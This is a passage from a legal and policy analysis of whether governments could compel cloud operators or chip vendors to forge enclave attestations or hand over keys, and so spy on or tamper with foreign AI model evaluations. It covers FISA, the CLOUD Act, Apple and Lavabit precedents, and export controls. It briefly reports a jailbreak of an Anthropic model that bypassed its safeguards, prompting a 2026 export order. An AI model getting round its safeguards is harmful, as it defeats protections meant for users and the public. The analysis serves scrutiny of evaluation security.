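The way the government obtained the stake is more worrying for foreign customers. Stan describes court papers, first reported by *WIRED*, from a shareholder's lawsuit. According to Intel's notes, a Commerce Department lawyer told the company's chief financial officer not to mistake the offer for a negotiation. According to a summary for the directors, the lawyer also warned that "rejection will have consequences" that he could not predict. The board had found the terms unattractive but approved the deal two days later. Intel's lawyers say the board negotiated and won better terms. A judge will hear the case on 10 December 2026.

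If the notes are accurate, officials pushed Intel into a major decision without a legal order. They could ask it to delay a security patch in the same way, and a foreign evaluator who had studied only the statutes would not have foreseen this kind of pressure.

The stake also gives the government a reason for restraint, because a scandal over false attestations would reduce the value of its shares. Intel earns more than 70% of its revenue from buyers outside the United States. TechRepublic's *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal* reports that Intel warned shareholders of "adverse reactions" abroad to the stake alone.

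### What the CLOUD Act reaches

European debates about American clouds usually focus on the CLOUD Act of 2018. The Act grew out of a dispute over whether an American warrant could reach emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft argued that it could not, and the case was before the Supreme Court when Congress changed the law. Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire (2020) explain in *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* that the Act made the case moot by confirming that American providers must produce electronic evidence wherever they store it.

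The central provision is a single sentence, which PolicyRisk's *18 U.S.C. § 2713* reproduces in full. It has four parts:

- It applies to providers of electronic communication services or remote computing services.
- It covers the contents of communications, and records or other information about a customer.
- The material must be in the provider's "possession, custody, or control".
- It makes no difference whether the material is inside or outside the United States.

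The provision extends existing duties to data abroad but does not create a new kind of order. Investigators ordinarily still need a judge's warrant to get the contents of a customer's files, based on probable cause that the files contain evidence of a crime. A provider can ask a court to cancel an order that conflicts with foreign law. The Act sets out a procedure for doing this when the foreign country has signed an agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia have. Otherwise, providers have to rely on comity, the older principle that courts should weigh another state's interests.

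In the example, the cloud operator is a provider of remote computing services. It has billing records, logs of when the evaluator connected, and encrypted copies of whatever the enclave wrote to disk. The Act covers all of these, even if the data centre is in Singapore. If the evaluator stored its keys in the operator's key service, the operator may also be able to decrypt the files.

If the evaluator keeps its own keys, the operator can hand over only ciphertext. Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes of Google Cloud told the French inquiry that Google answers judges' requests even when the material is unusable. Arnaud David of Amazon testified that the law requires a provider to supply only data it can technically access. Corine de Bilbao, head of Microsoft France, testified that when a customer uses confidential computing (the industry's name for processing data in enclaves) and holds the keys in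 its own vault, Microsoft cannot supply the data. All three companies sell this protection and so have an interest in this reading, but it fits the statute's wording.

The Act does not define "control". In civil lawsuits, some American courts ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain a document, and others ask whether it has the practical ability. Under the practical test, an operator that cannot read an enclave has no control over its contents. But if a cheap physical attack worked on the operator's own machines, a prosecutor could argue that the operator was able to obtain the contents and chose not to.

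The CLOUD Act provision does not fit Intel and NVIDIA well, because selling a chip is not a communication or computing service, and a root key is neither a customer's message nor a record about a customer. Intel's online services may hold records of who requested which certificates, and the government could demand those more easily. But the Act gives the government no clear way to obtain a false attestation.

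### Handing over data and changing a system

Microsoft testified to the French Senate on 10 June 2025. Senators were asking about data that the company handled for UGAP, a purchasing body that serves schools and town halls, according to heise online's *Not sovereign*. They asked Anton Carniaux, the legal director of Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without explicit French authorisation. *Legal Director confirmed*, an article by it-daily, reports that he replied under oath, "No, I cannot guarantee that." ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes another part of the testimony: "If we are compelled, we provide the data".

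At the 2026 hearing, Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, asked the three companies whether they would obey an American court order once they had run out of appeals. Google said it would. Microsoft and Amazon talked about their safeguards and past record instead, which Chatelain took as a yes. De Bilbao said Microsoft had never given a foreign government data from a French public body, and she mentioned a single case involving a private company in the previous three years.

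This testimony shows that American companies will obey a valid order to hand over data they have. It does not establish what they would do, or would have to do, if a government ordered them to change a system to obtain data they do not have. Enclaves and customer-held keys are a good defence against an order to hand over data, because the company has nothing readable to give, but a much weaker one against an order to change the system, because that order would be aimed at the enclave itself.

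Of the six acts described earlier, an order to hand over signing keys is closest to an ordinary demand for existing material, and an order for physical access resembles a search. Keeping quiet about a flaw only requires the company to withhold information. Certifying a key for a fake enclave, signing altered firmware and returning a false verification result all require the company to make something new and deceive its customer with it.

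De Bilbao testified that Microsoft does not give authorities its customers' encryption keys or any way around its protections. This is company policy, which a court might overrule. In the United States, it is disputed how far the government can order a company to change such a policy, including under FISA, the foreign intelligence surveillance law. Britain and Australia have statutes written to give their governments this power.

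### American technology under French control

S3NS is a French cloud company that the defence group Thales set up with Google. It runs Google's cloud software in France on machines that Google does not operate. Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* records that the service received SecNumCloud, France's security label for sensitive cloud services, on 17 December 2025.

Google owns 5% of S3NS. De Lescazes testified that Google has an observer's seat on the board but no vote or veto. According to Forrester's *S3NS Summit Highlights Sovereignty And Trusted Cloud Progress*, the label's rules allow a single company from outside the EU to hold at most 24% of the capital or votes, and all such companies together at most 39%. Thales controls S3NS, and the French state is Thales's largest shareholder.

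The two companies have also separated their work. Google places each update on a quarantined server and does not see what happens next. Thales, which has access to the source code, decides whether and when to install the update. Thales has also added security layers that Google cannot access and promised to keep the service going for twelve months if the updates stop.

If the Singaporean institute ran its test in a cloud like this, the US government would have little basis for a CLOUD Act demand to Google, because Google would not hold the data or have enough votes to make S3NS produce it. The US government also could not order S3NS to place the institute's job on a particular machine. S3NS could come under US jurisdiction if it did enough business in the United States, but its ties to Google alone would be a weak argument for jurisdiction.

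The remaining American influence comes through the technology. A government could order Google to hide a weakness in an update and hope that Thales missed it. Thales has to review updates continuously for about thirty services, and urgent patches leave it little time. De Lescazes said that Thales alone decides how quickly to install them. Intel could still sign a false certificate. S3NS reduces the danger because an attacker would also have to deceive or recruit a French company.

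Amazon has taken a different approach with its European Sovereign Cloud, launched in January 2026. The service has European staff and managers and its own copy of the source code. Lépine said Amazon had arranged for German and European law to apply first. But Amazon owns the service, so an American court could order the parent company to use its control. European employees might refuse an instruction that broke European law, which would at least make the conflict known within the company. Latombe asked Amazon for written details to rule out "sovereignty-washing".

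Bleu, a third model, uses Microsoft's technology but belongs to the French companies Orange and Capgemini. Microsoft owns none of it, so the United States can't claim legal power over Bleu through Microsoft's ownership. Bleu still depends on Microsoft for software.

### British and Australian orders to change a system

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows the home secretary to give a communications company a technical capability notice, which orders it to build or keep the ability to help with later surveillance warrants. A notice can require a company to be able to remove encryption it has applied, and ministers can send one to a company abroad. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the company may not disclose it without permission.

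Apple's dispute with the British government is an example. Apple's Advanced Data Protection feature keeps the keys to a user's iCloud backups on the user's own devices, so Apple cannot read the backups, much as a cloud operator cannot read an enclave. Apple withdrew the feature for British users in February 2025 after receiving a notice from the government. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, infers that Apple complied by withdrawing the feature.

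The British government wanted to keep even Apple's legal challenge secret, but the Investigatory Powers Tribunal refused in April 2025. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) describe what happened next in their later judgment. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. In October the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had issued a new order in September. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

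On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. It has not yet ruled on whether the notice was lawful, and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027. A government spokesperson told Martin that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help investigators. On that view, a company that makes itself unable to read its customers' data gives up an ability that the state may order it to keep, and the same objection could apply to an enclave.

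The secrecy also applied in the United States, Apple's home country. Carmichael and colleagues quote a letter in which two members of the US Congress, Ron Wyden and Warren Davidson, wrote that Britain had let Apple brief the vice president, the attorney general and their staff, but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress. An American developer might therefore be unable to learn from its representatives in Congress that a foreign government had ordered an American cloud company to weaken a product.

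It is less clear whether a notice could apply to an enclave. A large cloud company with British customers probably counts as a communications operator, but a chip maker fits the definition less well. The cloud company could also argue that the processor applies the encryption, using keys the company never has.

Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018 covers chip makers more plainly. It applies to companies that make or supply computing devices likely to be used in Australia, and to suppliers of some components. A technical assistance notice compels a company to give help it can already provide, while a technical capability notice compels it to develop a new ability to help. Anyone who discloses either notice without authorisation can face up to five years in prison.

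Neither notice can require a "systemic weakness", meaning one that affects a whole class of technology. But the definition excludes a weakness that a company introduces selectively into technology connected with a particular person. Handing over Intel's root key would clearly create a systemic weakness, since it would endanger every customer. A single false certificate, aimed at one evaluator and valid for one server, is harder to classify. The Act also forbids measures that create a material risk to other people's secure information, and Intel could argue that a certificate for a fake enclave might leak and be used by other attackers.

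Australia and Britain have less leverage over Intel than the United States does, whatever their statutes allow. A company can respond to a foreign order by withdrawing a product or leaving the market, as Apple partly did in Britain, but Intel cannot realistically leave the United States.

### China and the danger to developers abroad

Customers can avoid American jurisdiction by buying from Hygon or Huawei, but they then depend on China instead. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Its counterterrorism law of 2015 requires telecoms and internet companies to help the security services with decryption. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to cooperate when the police or security services need data for national security or criminal investigations, and bars them from giving data stored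 in China to foreign courts or police without permission. Rules from the same year require makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days, so the Chinese state may learn of a weakness in an enclave before its users do.

Legal experts disagree about how far these duties go. In 2018 Huawei submitted an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun arguing that Chinese law does not let the state order equipment makers to install backdoors. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied in 2019 that such limits mean little if companies cannot enforce them against the government. Enforceability is the main difference from the British case, in which Apple took the government to a tribunal and won a public ruling. The Chinese laws give a foreign evaluator choosing hardware at least as much reason for caution as the American ones.

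China also uses its power as a host state. Foreign cloud companies there work through local operators. Sinnet and NWCD run Amazon's Chinese data centres, and 21Vianet runs Microsoft's. In 2018 Apple moved Chinese users' iCloud accounts to a company owned by a provincial government, and Reuters reported that the encryption keys would be stored in China too. As with S3NS, a local company runs American technology, but here the arrangement gives the local government easier access to the data.

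The US government already has legal power over an American developer's weights, so the legal risks of an enclave matter more to the developer when it deploys its model abroad. The host state's police can enter the data centre, order the staff to cooperate and take the server to a laboratory. With enough time and a working physical attack, they could extract the weights without a false signature from Intel.

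The two sides of a test want the server in different places. A government evaluator in Singapore would be safer from American agents if the server were in its own building, but the American developer would then be relying on an enclave to protect its weights from the Singaporean government. Putting the server in a third country would keep both governments' police away from it, but would give the third country's government physical access to a machine holding both sides' secrets.

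## Whether US secret orders can require a false attestation

No American statute mentions attestation, and no published court decision orders a company to forge one. The claim that the US government could secretly require a false attestation rests on laws written for wiretaps and on court cases about phones and email. It holds only if five things are true:

1. A surveillance law covers the company.
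2. The law can require a positive act, such as signing firmware or certifying a key, and not only the handover of existing data.
3. The government's purpose is one that the law allows.
4. The order can stay secret.
5. The company obeys, or loses in court and then obeys.

### FISA and the lapse of Section 702

The most relevant law is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, or FISA. It created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret and usually hears only the government's side.

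Title I of FISA requires a court order for each target. The judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that the target uses the place or facility under surveillance. Under Section 702, which Congress added in 2008 as part of Title VII, the court approves general procedures for up to a year, and the government picks the targets itself, as long as it reasonably believes they are foreigners outside the United States. The government instructs companies through written directives.

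All of Title VII was automatically repealed on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to agree on a renewal, but surveillance continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing directives stay in force until they expire, and that the court can still hold a company in contempt for ignoring one. The court reportedly gave its latest one-year approval in March 2026, and The Intercept reported on 20 November that this approval runs until 17 March 2027.

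It is less clear whether the government could now send a directive to a company that had none when the law lapsed. The transition rule preserves the court's authorisation as well as the directives, so the government could argue that it can. If it cannot, Section 702 could reach Intel only if Intel already had a directive in June, and outsiders cannot know whether it did.

Congress may still restore Section 702. The attorney general and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA asked it to do so in November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026) describes Senator Mike Rounds's plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill before a new Democratic majority takes over. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wants the law renewed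 this year, because he expects the next Congress to pass "a very different 702". Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* (2026) reports that privacy groups want the renewal kept out of the defence bill. Congress had not decided by 18 November.

If no renewal passes before the court's approval expires, the government will generally have to go back to seeking a Title I order for each target.

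### Which companies the law covers

The government can issue Section 702 directives only to an "electronic communication service provider". Since 2008 that term has included any provider of remote computing services, which the U.S. Code defines as computer storage or processing offered to the public. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell such services, so the law covers cloud operators even without the later amendments.

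Chip vendors are a harder case. According to *Europe built sovereign clouds to escape US control*, a feature The Register published in May 2026, hardware manufacturers have counted as providers since Congress passed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) in April 2024, which would let the government secretly compel Intel and AMD to cooperate. The feature cites no statutory text for this claim. Techzine's *Europe's sovereign cloud has a blind spot* goes further, stating that the law requires the two companies to grant access.

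RISAA added a new category to the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, covering "any other service provider who has access to equipment" that is or may be used to carry or store communications. It excludes only hotels and similar places, homes, community facilities and restaurants. Congress also added "custodian" to the list of people connected with a provider who can receive a directive.

This wording does not mention manufacturers. Once a cloud operator installs an Intel processor in a server, the operator has access to the equipment and Intel does not. The government could argue that a company able to sign new firmware for a machine has a kind of access to it, but Intel cannot load that firmware onto a cloud operator's server on its own.

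The government has a stronger argument for including the vendors based on their online services than on their chips. Intel's certification service and NVIDIA's attestation service are services in the ordinary sense, and they run on servers that carry customers' requests. Read literally, the new category includes both companies on that basis alone, but it would also include most other businesses. The Brennan Center's *RISAA's Surveillance Expansion* objects that almost every American company, including barber shops and laundromats, provides some service and has access to a phone or a router.

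The government asked for such broad wording because it wanted to reverse two court rulings without revealing what kind of company they involved. The surveillance court had ruled in 2022 that a company challenging a directive was not a provider under the old definition, and an appeal court agreed in 2023. According to the Brennan Center, the *New York Times* identified the company as a data centre for cloud computing.

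To reassure the Senate, Garland (2024), then the attorney general, endorsed a letter from Assistant Attorney General Carlos Felipe Uriarte. Uriarte promised that the Justice Department would use the new category "exclusively" for the type of provider in the court case. He said that the number of such companies was "extremely small", and that the department would name them to Congress in a classified appendix and report on its use of the category every six months. *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (Warner, 2024) recorded the same understanding for the Senate Intelligence Committee twelve days after the bill became law.

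If the government keeps this promise, and the case was about a data centre, the 2024 amendment does not reach chip vendors. But a letter from one administration does not bind the next, and a court might give little weight to a committee statement written after the vote. The Senate committee tried to put the limit into law. Restore the Fourth's *Scope of FISA Sec 702 ECSP Provision Narrowed but Remains Classified* reproduces the text, which would have limited the new category to the service in the two secret court opinions. The House committee left the limit out of its bill, as The Record's *No FISA fix in annual intelligence policy bill approved by House panel* reported, and Congress never enacted the limit.

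Critics of the amendment hardly mention chip makers, though they had every reason to list the most alarming companies it might cover. *FISA 702 Reauthorization Amendments* (2024), from Marc Zwillinger's law firm ZwillGen, names data centres, commercial landlords, cleaning contractors and delivery staff. Zwillinger advised the surveillance court in the case behind the amendment. ZwillGen came closest to describing a company like Intel in 2023, when it warned that "custodian" in an earlier draft might include third parties who provide equipment to a covered business. A court could stretch that to include a chip supplier, but a custodian is normally someone who looks after something rather than supplies it.

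So The Register's claim goes well beyond the statute. It also leaves out Title I, which is older, has not lapsed and covers a wider range of helpers. Under the U.S. Code's *Issuance of order*, a judge can direct a "landlord, custodian, or other specified person" to assist with surveillance of a particular target, even if that person is not a communications provider. The government would need probable cause, but FISA defines a foreign power to include any component of a foreign government. A state-run safety institute meets that definition even if it has done nothing wrong. It would be much harder to show that a private foreign evaluator meets it.

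### Whether "assistance" includes signing something false

Under the U.S. Code's *Procedures for targeting certain persons outside the United States*, a directive can require "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary to accomplish the acquisition". Title I of FISA uses nearly the same phrase, with "technical assistance". Neither part of the law lists what a company might have to do. The U.S. Code's protection against lawsuits over such help defines assistance to include information, facilities "or another form of assistance", which does little to narrow the term.

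One limit that does appear in both places is that the company's help must cause "a minimum of interference" with the services it provides to the target. The ordinary wiretap law for criminal cases has the same limit, and in 2003 a federal appeals court in California applied it to a company that ran an emergency assistance system in cars. The FBI had used the system's microphone to listen to people in one car. The court held that the wiretap law could compel a company that served the target and was uniquely placed to help. But it ruled against the FBI, two to one, because the customer could not use the emergency service while agents were listening.

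Intel is uniquely placed to certify an Intel key. It also provides a service to the evaluator in a limited sense, because the evaluator fetches certificates from it. The dispute would then be over whether the order interferes with that service. The government could argue that it does not, because a fake enclave would still run the test as usual. Intel could answer that customers pay extra for an enclave only to get confidentiality, which a fake one does not provide. The surveillance court does not have to follow the California ruling, though it would probably consider it.

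The best public evidence that FISA can make a company change its systems concerns Yahoo. In October 2016, Menn of Reuters reported that Yahoo had secretly built software the year before to search all its customers' incoming email for information US intelligence wanted. The *New York Times* then reported that the surveillance court had ordered the search, and that Yahoo had adapted its existing filter for spam and images of child abuse. Yahoo called the Reuters report misleading. If the reports are right, a secret order has required a company to alter working software, but not to sign a false statement for its customers to rely on.

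### The All Writs Act and the Apple cases

Where a surveillance statute doesn't address an issue, the government can turn to the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue "all writs necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". Once a court has issued a valid warrant, the Act may let it order other people to help carry the warrant out, though the Act itself creates no power to search anyone. The surveillance court is also a federal court, so the government could try the same argument there in secret.

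The leading case is *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977). The Supreme Court upheld an order that made a phone company help the FBI record the numbers dialled by suspected illegal gamblers. The Court reasoned that the company was closely connected to the matter because the suspects were using its lines, that the burden on the company was small, and that the FBI could not record the numbers without its help.

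On 16 February 2016 Sheri Pym, a magistrate judge, ordered Apple to help the FBI guess the passcode to an iPhone. Syed Farook, who with his wife had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, had used the phone for work. The phone might erase its data after ten wrong passcodes, so the order proposed that Apple write a version of its operating system without the limits on guessing, code it to run only on that phone, and sign it so that the phone would accept it.

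For an enclave, the equivalent would be a special firmware build that Intel signs for a single server. Apple's objections are therefore the ones Intel would be likely to raise:

- Congress had considered making companies like Apple build in access for the police, and had not done so. A 1994 law on wiretaps requires phone companies to make their networks tappable, but it does not let the police dictate the design of equipment.
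- The burden was too great. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten staff between two and four weeks, and expected many more requests once it had complied.
- Code is speech, so the order would force Apple to say something it did not believe, in breach of the First Amendment.

The government answered that the burden was modest for such a large company, and that Apple's own design had created the problem. In a footnote, its lawyers wrote that the FBI could instead change the software itself if it had Apple's source code and signing key. The government had not asked for them because it thought Apple would like that even less.

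No court decided who was right. The day before the hearing, the government asked for a delay because someone had offered another way into the phone. A week later the government said it had the data, and the judge cancelled the order.

A court in New York had meanwhile reached the opposite conclusion. The police had an iPhone belonging to Jun Feng, a drug dealer who had pleaded guilty. Apple could bypass the phone's older software without writing anything new, and it had helped in dozens of similar cases. On 29 February 2016, the magistrate judge, James Orenstein, still refused to order Apple to help. He reasoned that the All Writs Act could not give the government a power that Congress had considered and declined to grant, and that Apple was not closely connected to Feng's crime merely because it had made the phone. The government appealed, then dropped the case in April when someone supplied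 the passcode.

Decisions by magistrate judges do not bind other courts, so the question is as open now as it was in 2016. Orenstein's view of manufacturers would help Intel if other judges adopted it, because Intel's connection to an evaluator is at least as remote as Apple's was to Feng.

A false certificate differs from Apple's software in ways that mostly favor Intel. Apple's signature would have been true, because the software would have come from Apple. A certificate for a fake enclave would falsely state that a key belongs to a genuine chip, and judges may be more reluctant to force a company to lie than to force it to write code. Farook was also a dead murderer whose employer owned the phone and had agreed to the search, while a foreign safety institute is suspected of nothing. However, certifying one key takes almost no work, so Intel would have to argue that the burden was the damage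 to its business if customers found out, rather than weeks of engineering.

### Lavabit and the demand for keys

The US government sought a key rather than a signature from Lavabit, a small encrypted email service in Texas. In June 2013 the FBI obtained an order to record data about one customer's messages, such as the addresses, as they were sent. Court papers accidentally published in 2016 confirmed that the customer was Edward Snowden. Lavabit encrypted its connections, so the FBI's recording device would have captured nothing useful. Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, refused to remove the encryption.

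In July the government obtained a warrant for the private keys that protected the connections of all of Lavabit's roughly 400,000 customers. Levison offered to write a program, for $3,500, that would collect only the target account's data, but the government refused. It promised to look only at the target's data. Judge Claude Hilton accepted that promise and ordered Levison to hand over the keys. Levison supplied them as eleven pages of tiny print, which the FBI called illegible. Hilton then imposed a fine of $5,000 a day. Two days later Levison handed over usable keys and closed the company.

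An appeals court upheld the fine in April 2014, but it did not decide whether the law allows the government to demand a company's master keys. Levison had not raised the main legal arguments properly before Hilton, so the court refused to consider them.

Lavabit is the nearest precedent for an order to hand over Intel's signing keys. In that case, a judge ordered the company to surrender a key that protected every customer so that the government could reach one of them. But Lavabit's keys decrypted the messages that the FBI was entitled to collect, while Intel's root key would only help the government set up a fake enclave. A court might find that help too indirect to count as assistance with surveillance. A single certificate would also serve the same purpose with less danger to other customers.

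### Whether weights and test questions are a permitted target

FISA surveillance must aim to collect foreign intelligence information. The definition is loose for foreigners. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), it includes information about a foreign power or territory that relates to American defence, security or foreign affairs. A foreign government's secret questions about biological weapons would qualify, because they show what its experts know and fear. Its private assessment of an American model would also qualify.

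Section 702 also deals mainly with communications. The U.S. Code defines an electronic communication broadly, as a transfer of data of any kind over a wire, radio or similar system, with a few exceptions such as tone-only pagers. The recipient doesn't have to be human, so the definition covers a question that an evaluator in Singapore sends to an enclave in Virginia, as well as a set of weights that a developer uploads.

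Data that never crosses a network, such as a result the model calculates inside the enclave, fits less well. For machines in the United States, the government can also use FISA's separate rules for physical searches, which cover inspecting and copying information on property that a foreign power uses. These rules also require a court order based on probable cause, and they allow the court to direct a landlord or custodian to help.

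An American developer's weights are mostly outside Section 702. The government may not use it to target an American company, or to deliberately collect communications when it knows that the sender and all the recipients are in the United States. A European or Asian developer that uploads weights from abroad has no such protection. President Biden's 2022 order on signals intelligence barred the agencies from collecting foreign trade secrets to give American companies a commercial advantage. But it allowed them to collect trade secrets for national security, and officials now discuss frontier AI as a national security matter. A president can change such an order without Congress.

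FISA gives the government much less basis for falsifying a test's results than for reading its questions. Surveillance law authorises the government to acquire information, and changing a model's scores doesn't do that. If Intel certified a fake enclave under a FISA order, the order could cover reading the evaluator's questions, but nothing in the statute would cover sending back invented results. Whoever ran the fake enclave could still change the scores illegally.

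### How long an order can stay secret

Secrecy is the easiest of the five conditions to establish. Section 702 directives and Title I orders require the company to help in a way that protects the secrecy of the surveillance, and to keep any records under security rules that the government approves. The court's orders are classified. Companies may publish how many orders and directives they receive only in wide bands, and a company that reports a band starting at zero may have received none.

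In practice, these rules have kept companies' involvement secret for long periods. Yahoo challenged the forerunner of Section 702 in 2007 and lost on appeal in 2008, but the public did not learn that Yahoo was the challenger until 2013. The company that won in 2022 and 2023 is still officially anonymous. Yahoo's email search stayed secret for more than a year, even though Reuters reported that the company's security team found the software within weeks and at first thought hackers had installed it.

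Uriarte told the Senate that Congress receives a copy of every Section 702 directive, so members of the intelligence committees could object to one addressed to Intel. But they answer to American voters and could not warn a foreign institute.

The FBI also issues national security letters, which need no judge's approval and usually forbid the recipient to mention them. An appeals court upheld the gag rules in 2017. These letters cannot require a false attestation, because they cover only existing records, such as a customer's name and billing history. At most, the FBI could use one to learn which evaluator had rented which machine.

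### Whether the company would fight

A company that receives a directive can ask the surveillance court to cancel it. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center says in Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) that the court has 30 days to resolve a challenge and would soon compel compliance. A company that refuses risks a fine of $250,000 a day. When the government sought that fine against Yahoo, it asked the court to double it every week, so the total would have exceeded $25 million in the first month.

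The law also makes it easy for companies to comply. The government pays the company for its work, and customers cannot sue it for giving help that a valid order required. Reuters reported that Yahoo did not contest the email search, partly because its executives expected to lose, as the company had in 2008.

Intel and NVIDIA would have stronger reasons to resist than an email provider does. If an order to hand over a customer's email leaks, it does the provider little harm, because such orders are widely known to exist. A forged attestation would discredit a product that Intel and NVIDIA sell on the promise that its attestations can be trusted. They would also have better legal arguments than Yahoo did. The anonymous data centre company won with an argument about the legal definition of a provider, and Intel would make that argument first, but Congress changed the definition within about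 a year of the company's win.

However, they would have to fight without public support. In 2016 Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, published an open letter to customers on the day of the judge's order, and dozens of companies and experts backed Apple in court. Under a FISA order, publishing a letter like Cook's could be a crime. Intel also does not have the option of closing, as Levison did with Lavabit. A vendor that lost its last appeal would almost certainly comply.

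### Why public law cannot settle the question

The evidence is much firmer for cloud operators than for chip vendors:

| Condition | Cloud operator | Intel or NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| A surveillance law covers the company | Firm | Doubtful under Section 702, arguable under Title I |
| The law can require the act | Likely for changes to its own service, on the evidence of Yahoo | Untested for a false certificate or altered firmware |
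| The purpose is allowed | Firm for a foreign government's questions, weak for falsifying scores | The same |
| The order can stay secret | Firm | Firm |
| The company obeys in the end | Likely | Likely, after a harder fight |

A false attestation under the vendor's root key requires the vendor's cooperation, so the doubts in the last column matter most. On the public record, ordering Intel to certify a fake enclave would be a new use of the law, and Intel would have a fair chance of defeating the order. Ordering Google or Microsoft to place a customer's job on a particular server would be much closer to what courts have already approved.

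A foreign evaluator's lawyers could reach this view and still be wrong, because courts have interpreted American surveillance law in secret before. From 2001 the Patriot Act let the FBI obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. In 2006 the surveillance court accepted that this covered the phone records of almost everyone in the United States. This interpretation was not apparent from the statute's text, and the public learned of it only when Snowden leaked one of the orders in 2013. Two years later an ordinary appeals court held that the statute had never allowed this collection.

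Similarly, the surveillance court may have ruled that "assistance" includes signing code, or that it does not, or it may never have considered the question. Even in the published opinions on the definition of a provider, the service is blacked out.

The evaluator also cannot easily get an answer by suing. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and human rights groups challenged Section 702 because they expected it to capture their calls with people abroad. The Supreme Court dismissed the case 5–4 because they could not prove that the government had intercepted anything. An evaluator holding a forged attestation would have better evidence than they did, but would first have to discover the forgery.

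## Export controls and sanctions as a way to cut off enclaves and models

A government that cannot get a false attestation, or does not need one, can instead withhold the hardware, updates, certificates or model that an evaluator relies on. Nobody has to sign anything false, and the evaluator's questions stay secret, but the evaluator can no longer repeat its tests.

Customers who are cut off from an enclave or model usually notice within hours, unlike victims of spying, and they can protest, sue or look for another supplier. Cutting off access gathers no information, so it suits a government that wants to keep a technology away from someone or wants something to bargain with. It also has a firmer legal basis than forging an attestation. American officials have cut off foreign chip customers for years, and in June 2026 they did the same to users of an AI model.

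### How American export rules follow a product abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, runs the Export Administration Regulations. Items "subject to" these rules include everything inside the United States and "all U.S. origin items wherever located" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2001). They also include foreign products with more than a set share of American content and some products that foreign factories make using American technology. The rules also apply to NVIDIA's accelerators, which are made in Taiwan.

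Being subject to the rules does not mean that every sale needs a licence. As the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* explain, that depends on the item, the destination, the user and the use. Where an item does need a licence, the requirement can cover more than shipments from the United States:

- Re-export, which means sending the item from one foreign country to another. A Singaporean cloud company that moved a server to Malaysia would be re-exporting the chips in it.
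- Transfer within a foreign country, when the item gets a new user or a new use.
- Release of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, known as a deemed export. The rules treat this as an export to the person's home country. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreigners.

The bureau normally sets licence requirements in published rules. It can act faster with an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular transactions. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government does not publish these letters and has often used them to stop chip exports to China. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July 2026 that the letters do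 not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications.

These letters are still much less secret than a surveillance order. Anthropic announced the one it received on the same day.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defending against cyberattacks.

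Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the letter placed export controls on both models for every location outside the United States and every foreign person inside it. That included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the controls also covered people defending the computer networks of America's partners. Anthropic's other models were not affected.

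The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. The company therefore shut off both models for everyone, even though the order did not require it to cut off Americans.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The two sides disagree about how serious it was. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The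 company later tested older and weaker models, including some from competitors, and found they could identify the same software flaws.

Lutnick relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June he let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations listed in an annex, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). This second letter also exempted foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 at first went back only to approved American organisations. By the time Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and had promised the government early access to future models that matter for national security.

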